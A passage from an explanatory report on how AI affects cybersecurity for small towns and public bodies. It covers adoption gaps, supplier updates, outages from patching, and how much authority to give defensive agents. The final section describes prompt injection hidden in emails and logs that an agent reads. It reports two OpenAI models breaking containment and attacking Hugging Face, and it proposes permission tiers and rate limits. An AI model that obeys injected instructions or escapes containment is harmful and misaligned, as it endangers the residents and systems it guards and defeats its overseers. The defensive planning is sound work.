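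Public bodies can also lose access to AI models. In June 2026, Anthropic needed the US government's permission to restore some organisations' access to Mythos (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). A town that relied on one model for overnight monitoring could lose access for reasons unrelated to the town.

### Does AI narrow the gap or widen it?

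Brian Calkin, technology chief at the Center for Internet Security, thinks AI could be a "game changer" for state and local defenders (Center for Internet Security, 2026). Small bodies mainly lack skilled labour, and AI makes some of that labour cheap. The opposing view is that large organisations will gain more, because they get the tools first and have the staff to act on the results. That would produce the "digital divide" the NCSC expects.

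If a tool made every hour of security work five times as productive, a county with ten security staff could do the work of 50, and a town with a fifth of one person's time could do the work of one full-time employee. The gap between them would grow from 9.8 workers to 49, but the town might benefit more because it could now cover the basics.

The type of attacker determines whether a town's own improvement matters more than its position relative to other towns. A criminal with a cheap agent may attack every town that is profitable, in which case a town's safety depends on its own defences. The attacker in Amazon's account moved on to easier targets, and a town becomes safer from that kind of attacker only if it improves faster than others.

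Adoption data so far support the pessimists. In a 2026 NASCIO survey, 23 states used AI in their cybersecurity operations and 21 more planned to within a year, according to *Cyberattackers are using AI. Local governments must, too* (Miller, 2026). Miller works for an AI company, but the figures are NASCIO's. Comparable figures for small towns are scarce, but in the Wisconsin survey the leaders who used AI also came from larger communities. The utilities at a meeting OpenAI held in September together serve more than half the US population, so many of them must be large.

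Towns may also get strong models too late to have a head start on criminals. Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its security product in August, about four months after the first large organisations got Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Verified public-sector teams waited nearly eight months for Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's government cloud. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so criminals could have a comparable model at about the same time as a town.

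The figures on speed come from AI companies and their partners. Anthropic says one state's security team found more than 40 flaws within hours, and Booz Allen estimated its own time savings. Neither figure shows how long the repairs took or whether outages became rarer or shorter.

An open letter OpenAI published in August proposes better measures: how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether fixes work. The MS-ISAC pilot could supply some of this data, because its members vary in size. It could record the days between finding a flaw and confirming the fix, before and after members got the tools. If small members cut that time by a larger proportion than big ones, the gap between them would be narrowing.

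Even then, the improvement might come from the pilot's hands-on help and not from AI. The Water Watch Center, a service run by people, offers a useful comparison. This joint effort of the National Rural Water Association and the hacker group DEF CON Franklin pays security firms to monitor rural water utilities at no charge to them. It has reached 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). Timing the responses to test break-ins at utilities in both programmes could show which programme is faster.

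Any such help would have to grow a great deal to reach most water systems. More than 100 have contacted the centre since August, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026), but Texas alone has more than 7,400 public water systems.

### Help that arrives through suppliers

A town can benefit from defensive AI if its suppliers use it, even if the town doesn't. Most of the flaws that affect state and local governments are in products they buy or in open-source software, Rose told Quinlan. A supplier that finds a flaw before criminals do, and fixes it, protects every customer who gets the update.

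The employee's workload depends heavily on how updates are delivered. The supplier of hosted software installs each fix once for everyone, and automatic updates install fixes overnight on the town's computers. The employee has to install fixes for older software on the town's own server. In the example above, if the town switched to hosted or automatically updated products for the software containing half of the 34 dangerous flaws, the employee would have 17 left to fix, which would take under 19 hours with a ranking tool.

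AI makes little-used court and permit software easier to attack, but it could also help the makers of that software defend it. Models make it cheaper for a company with 50 county customers to review its own code, and counties could require these reviews in their contracts.

Much of the software that suppliers build on is open source, and volunteers often maintain it. Constantin reports that Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund to help secure this software and offers maintainers free scans, but that no human checks the findings before maintainers receive them. Maintainers then have the same problem as a town with a long list of findings and too little time to work through it.

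Suppliers cannot fix everything. They no longer update some old products, and an update to a firewall does nothing about its weak password.

### When updates cause outages

More fixes also mean more chances to break something. During a wave of outages in November 2026, many government bodies lost access to Microsoft's Outlook email, and some to shared files or Teams messaging. Quinlan attributed the outages to IT administration problems, not attacks. Experts at the Center for Internet Security expect more frequent disruption as disclosures rise, and Rose advises governments to plan a backup way to communicate.

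Suppose a town has a 5% yearly chance of a ransomware outage lasting 30 days, or an average of 1.5 days a year. If automatic updates halve that risk, they save 0.75 days a year. They would lose more time than they save if a bad update stopped the same services for one day every year, but not if it did so once every three years. This leaves out stolen data, which strengthens the case for updating. A town can reduce the risk from bad updates by installing each update on one computer a day before the others, though emergency dispatch needs more careful testing.

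### Giving a defensive agent the keys

If an agent only reports problems, the town's employee still has to act on them. To isolate computers, reset passwords and install updates itself, the agent needs administrator rights, which intruders look for. It also has to read emails, file names and activity records that attackers can write, so they can try to hide instructions for it there (prompt injection). Developers cannot yet guarantee how an agent will behave. Cybersecurity Dive reports that two OpenAI models broke containment and attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI company.

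Even a very accurate agent will make mistakes if it handles enough alerts. If a town gets 2,000 harmless alerts a month and the agent wrongly shuts something down in response to one in 10,000, that will happen about 2.4 times a year. Requiring a person to approve every action would prevent this, but an intruder can take over a network in a few hours while that person is asleep. A town could instead set the agent's permissions according to how much harm a false alarm would do.

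| Action | Harm if the alarm is false | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one office computer | One person loses a morning's work | Agent |
| Suspend one staff account | One person cannot log in | Agent |
| Shut down a shared server | A whole office stops | Person on call |
| Disconnect dispatch or water controls | Residents could be in danger | Person who has a manual fallback ready |
| Delete files or change backups | Records may be lost for good | Agent has no access |

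In Lake City, an agent that could disconnect office computers might have done in seconds what IT workers did on foot, and might have started before staff arrived. But an attacker who hijacked the agent could disconnect every office computer just as quickly. A limit of, say, ten computers an hour would contain that damage but also let real ransomware spread further, so the agent should call someone as soon as it reaches the limit.
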